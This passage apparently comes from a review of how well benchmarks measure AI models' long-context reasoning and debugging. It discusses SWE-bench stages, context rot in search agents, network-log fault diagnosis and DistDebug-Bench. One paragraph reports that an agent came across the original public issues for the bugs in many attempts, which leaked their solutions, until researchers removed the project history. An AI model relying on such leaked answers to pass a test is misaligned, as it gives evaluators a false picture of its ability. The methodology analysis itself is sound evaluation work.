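*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified in two stages. In the agentic stage, models explored the project with shell commands and edited it step by step. GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of the bugs and DeepSeek-R1-0528 about 30%. Their conversations mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so a good score in this stage doesn't show that a model handles long inputs well. Failed attempts tended to be longer than successful ones, but hard bugs also take more steps, and Raju and colleagues say they can't tell whether length or difficulty explains the failures.

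In the long-input stage, the model got a 64,000-token prompt and had to write the fix at once. The prompt included every file that needed changing, along with code that a keyword search had ranked as relevant to the bug report. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Raju and colleagues conclude that long inputs of this kind exceed the models' effective reasoning capacity.

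GPT-5-nano's fall from 31% to zero is large enough to rule out chance, but the two stages differ in much more than length:

- The agent could run code and correct its mistakes, while the single prompt allowed one attempt.
- The search results in the long prompt resembled the relevant code, so they were distractors and not neutral filler.
- In the long-input stage the model had to write a patch, a list of changes with exact line numbers.

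Many of the failures were of the last kind. Some patches had impossible line numbers, and others changed files that didn't exist. The order for sorting failures in the previous section puts a patch that can't be applied under "wrong format" until someone checks whether the intended change was right.

Sepidband and colleagues' results make length an even less likely cause. GPT-5-mini also had one attempt per bug on the same benchmark, and it fixed 59% with an average of 96,000 tokens of code. It is a stronger model than GPT-5-nano, and the prompt told it which files to change. It could also reply by quoting the old code and giving the replacement, which needs no line numbers. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

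The same doubt applies to some of LongCodeBench's scores. GPT-4.1 fixed 1% of the bugs at 32,000 tokens and 1% or 2% at every longer length, while the older GPT-4o fixed 11% at 32,000. Rando and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models are specialising in other tasks, but they asked for patches with line numbers, and a model that gets this format wrong will fail at every length.

Raju and colleagues could have tested their explanation with a third stage, in which the model writes the same kind of patch from a short prompt containing only the files to change. If GPT-5-nano still fixed nothing, the 64,000-token context would not be the cause. This is the same evidence-alone check used in the controlled tasks, and it doesn't require a generator.

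### Text that builds up during the work

Most synthetic tasks give the model a finished text that it had no part in producing. An agent's context, by contrast, grows as the agent works, and much of it is the agent's own reasoning and the results of searches it chose to run.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, on questions that take many web or database searches to answer. As the context grew, and long before the window was full, the models became more likely to give up or to give a wrong answer while stating in their reasoning that they were unsure of it. On BrowseComp, one of the question sets, GLM-4.7 ended 58% of its runs in one of these two ways and never ran out of context.

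Long runs usually come from hard questions, so Xia and colleagues ran every question five times and grouped the questions by how often the model succeeded. Among the failed runs, giving up and unsure answers were common even on questions that the model usually got right. The researchers also had another model label whether the agent was making progress at each step. Among runs with similar context lengths, those with more steps without progress were more likely to end in giving up or an unsure answer. Longer runs were also more likely to end that way when the rates of such steps were similar.

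That is still a correlation, but they also changed the context itself. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp. In the second row, a program deletes all search results but the latest whenever the context reaches 32,000 tokens. In the third, the main agent hands parts of the work to other agents, which send back only summaries.

| Method | Correct | Gave up or unsure and wrong | No answer | Searches and other tool calls |
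|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 22 |
| Delete old results | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 41 |
| Hand work to other agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57 |

With less old material in its context, the model searched for longer and found more answers, but it sometimes reached the 100-turn limit without one. Telling it to continue after it had given up lowered the rate of such failures only from 53.4% to 53.0%. Since the same model could continue productively once the old results were gone, the accumulated context was at least part of the cause. Supporting the third conclusion requires this kind of experiment.

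Xia and colleagues attribute the failures to the traces of unsuccessful searches. Deleting old results removes those traces but also shortens the context, so the experiment doesn't show whether the failed searches or the length alone caused the failures. It does suggest that the model's own reasoning was not the main problem, since the reasoning stayed in the context. Replacing the failed results with the same amount of neutral text would separate the two explanations. Xia and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-5.4 because their reasoning is hidden, so it is unknown whether those models give up in the same way.

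A benchmark of single prompts would not have revealed this failure. The closest finding from a controlled task is that models produce shorter reasoning after irrelevant text, as in Rodionov and colleagues' experiment with Shakespeare's plays.

### Knowing what normal looks like

The prompt for the stock log states the rule that the log breaks. Georgiev and colleagues also built 16 logs for which the model has to know the rules already. These logs come from a simulated network of five or six small devices that pass each other's messages toward a central device using RPL, a real routing protocol. The simulator introduced one of seven faults into each of 14 logs and none into the other two.

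The logs contain no mention of the fault. In a "silent cycle", for example, two devices forward messages to each other because they have outdated information, so the messages loop between them. The main symptom is that some expected traffic is missing. To get credit, a model had to name the fault and the affected devices, and say when the fault began to within 15 seconds.

The five chat products diagnosed between four and eight of the 16 network logs correctly. GPT-5.5 got five right, although it had answered 76 of 78 questions correctly on the other logs, which had up to 50,000 events. The network logs cover three minutes and need little calculation, so neither length nor the lack of a calculator explains the difference.

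Strict scoring explains some of the failures. GPT-5.5 named the right type of fault in eight of the 14 faulty logs, and o3 and Claude Opus 4.7 each did so in 11. On both silent cycles, four of the five products found the loop and the right devices but missed the starting time. With only 16 logs, a score of eight has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way.

A program planted these faults too, so they are no more natural than those in the stock log. They are harder because the model must know how a healthy network behaves to notice what is missing. A generator can produce such tasks, but a low score then combines gaps in knowledge with problems in reading the log. A designer who wants to study length therefore has good reason to state the rules in the prompt. The resulting score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a network engineer's logs, where nobody writes the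 rules down.

### Unclear reports and the choice of what to read

Planted bugs can look convincing, as WitnessGym's did to the models that compared them with historical ones, without being reported the way real bugs are. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 bugs that users and developers reported in 11 large distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. An agent receives the original report, any attached evidence and the code from before the fix, and must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Only 20 of the 120 reports include logs.

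Three people labelled the faulty blocks for each bug. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 72.6% of these blocks on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 86% of the right files, so it often reached the right file but missed the faulty block. Fewer than half of the blocks it named were correct.

Jiang and colleagues grouped the bugs by how much their reports revealed. The table shows the share of faulty blocks found when the report did not record where the program crashed.

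| The report | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Names the faulty method | 82.8% | 94.8% |
| Names none of the faulty code | 44.9% | 65.6% |

A bug report that names the method is close to a named-target question, and one that describes only symptoms is closer to a find-any question. The newer model did better on both kinds of report, but it still scored 29 points lower on those that describe only symptoms. This comparison isn't controlled, because bugs that users can't trace to a method may be harder in other ways. An experimenter could test this by removing the method's name from the reports that include it and rerunning the agents.

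Benchmarks of real bugs often leave out the unclear cases. Rando and colleagues discarded ambiguous bug reports by hand, and designers of controlled tasks also reject underspecified bugs. They are right to do so if they want every wrong answer to be the model's fault. But 50 of the 120 reports in DistDebug-Bench name none of the faulty code, so a test without such reports leaves out a large part of debugging.

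Solutions to real bugs are often public, a weakness that generated bugs avoid. In early runs, GPT-5.4 came across the original issue's number in 102 of 360 attempts. After Jiang and colleagues removed the later history of each project, this fell to four. In a separate check on reports that didn't name the faulty code, a model named 21% of the faulty functions without access to the project, compared with 47% with access. The 21% may reflect both memory and informed guessing.

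An agent searching a whole project also chooses what enters its context, so its choices determine the context length. Reading more does not guarantee a better diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra used about 130,000 tokens per attempt, while MiMo v2.5 Pro used 2.6 million and found only 62% of the faulty blocks.

In attempts to diagnose a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates distributed systems, success depended heavily on how the model searched one machine's log. The attached log contained the error that was key to the diagnosis, `BufferUnderflowException`, and the model opened it early in both successful and failed attempts. In the successful attempts, it searched the log for the word "Exception". In the failed ones, it looked at particular line numbers or searched for messages about how the machines elect a leader, and it followed other, temporary errors that it found instead.

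Agents that began in the wrong files seldom recovered. Of the 124 attempts that Jiang and colleagues could trace, only 26 ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent had opened. In another ZooKeeper bug, the bug report emphasized how machines reach agreement, so agents searched only the folder for that process, but the fault was in the folder above it. A model that receives all the code in its prompt can't miss a fault by failing to open the file, though it can still overlook the faulty line.
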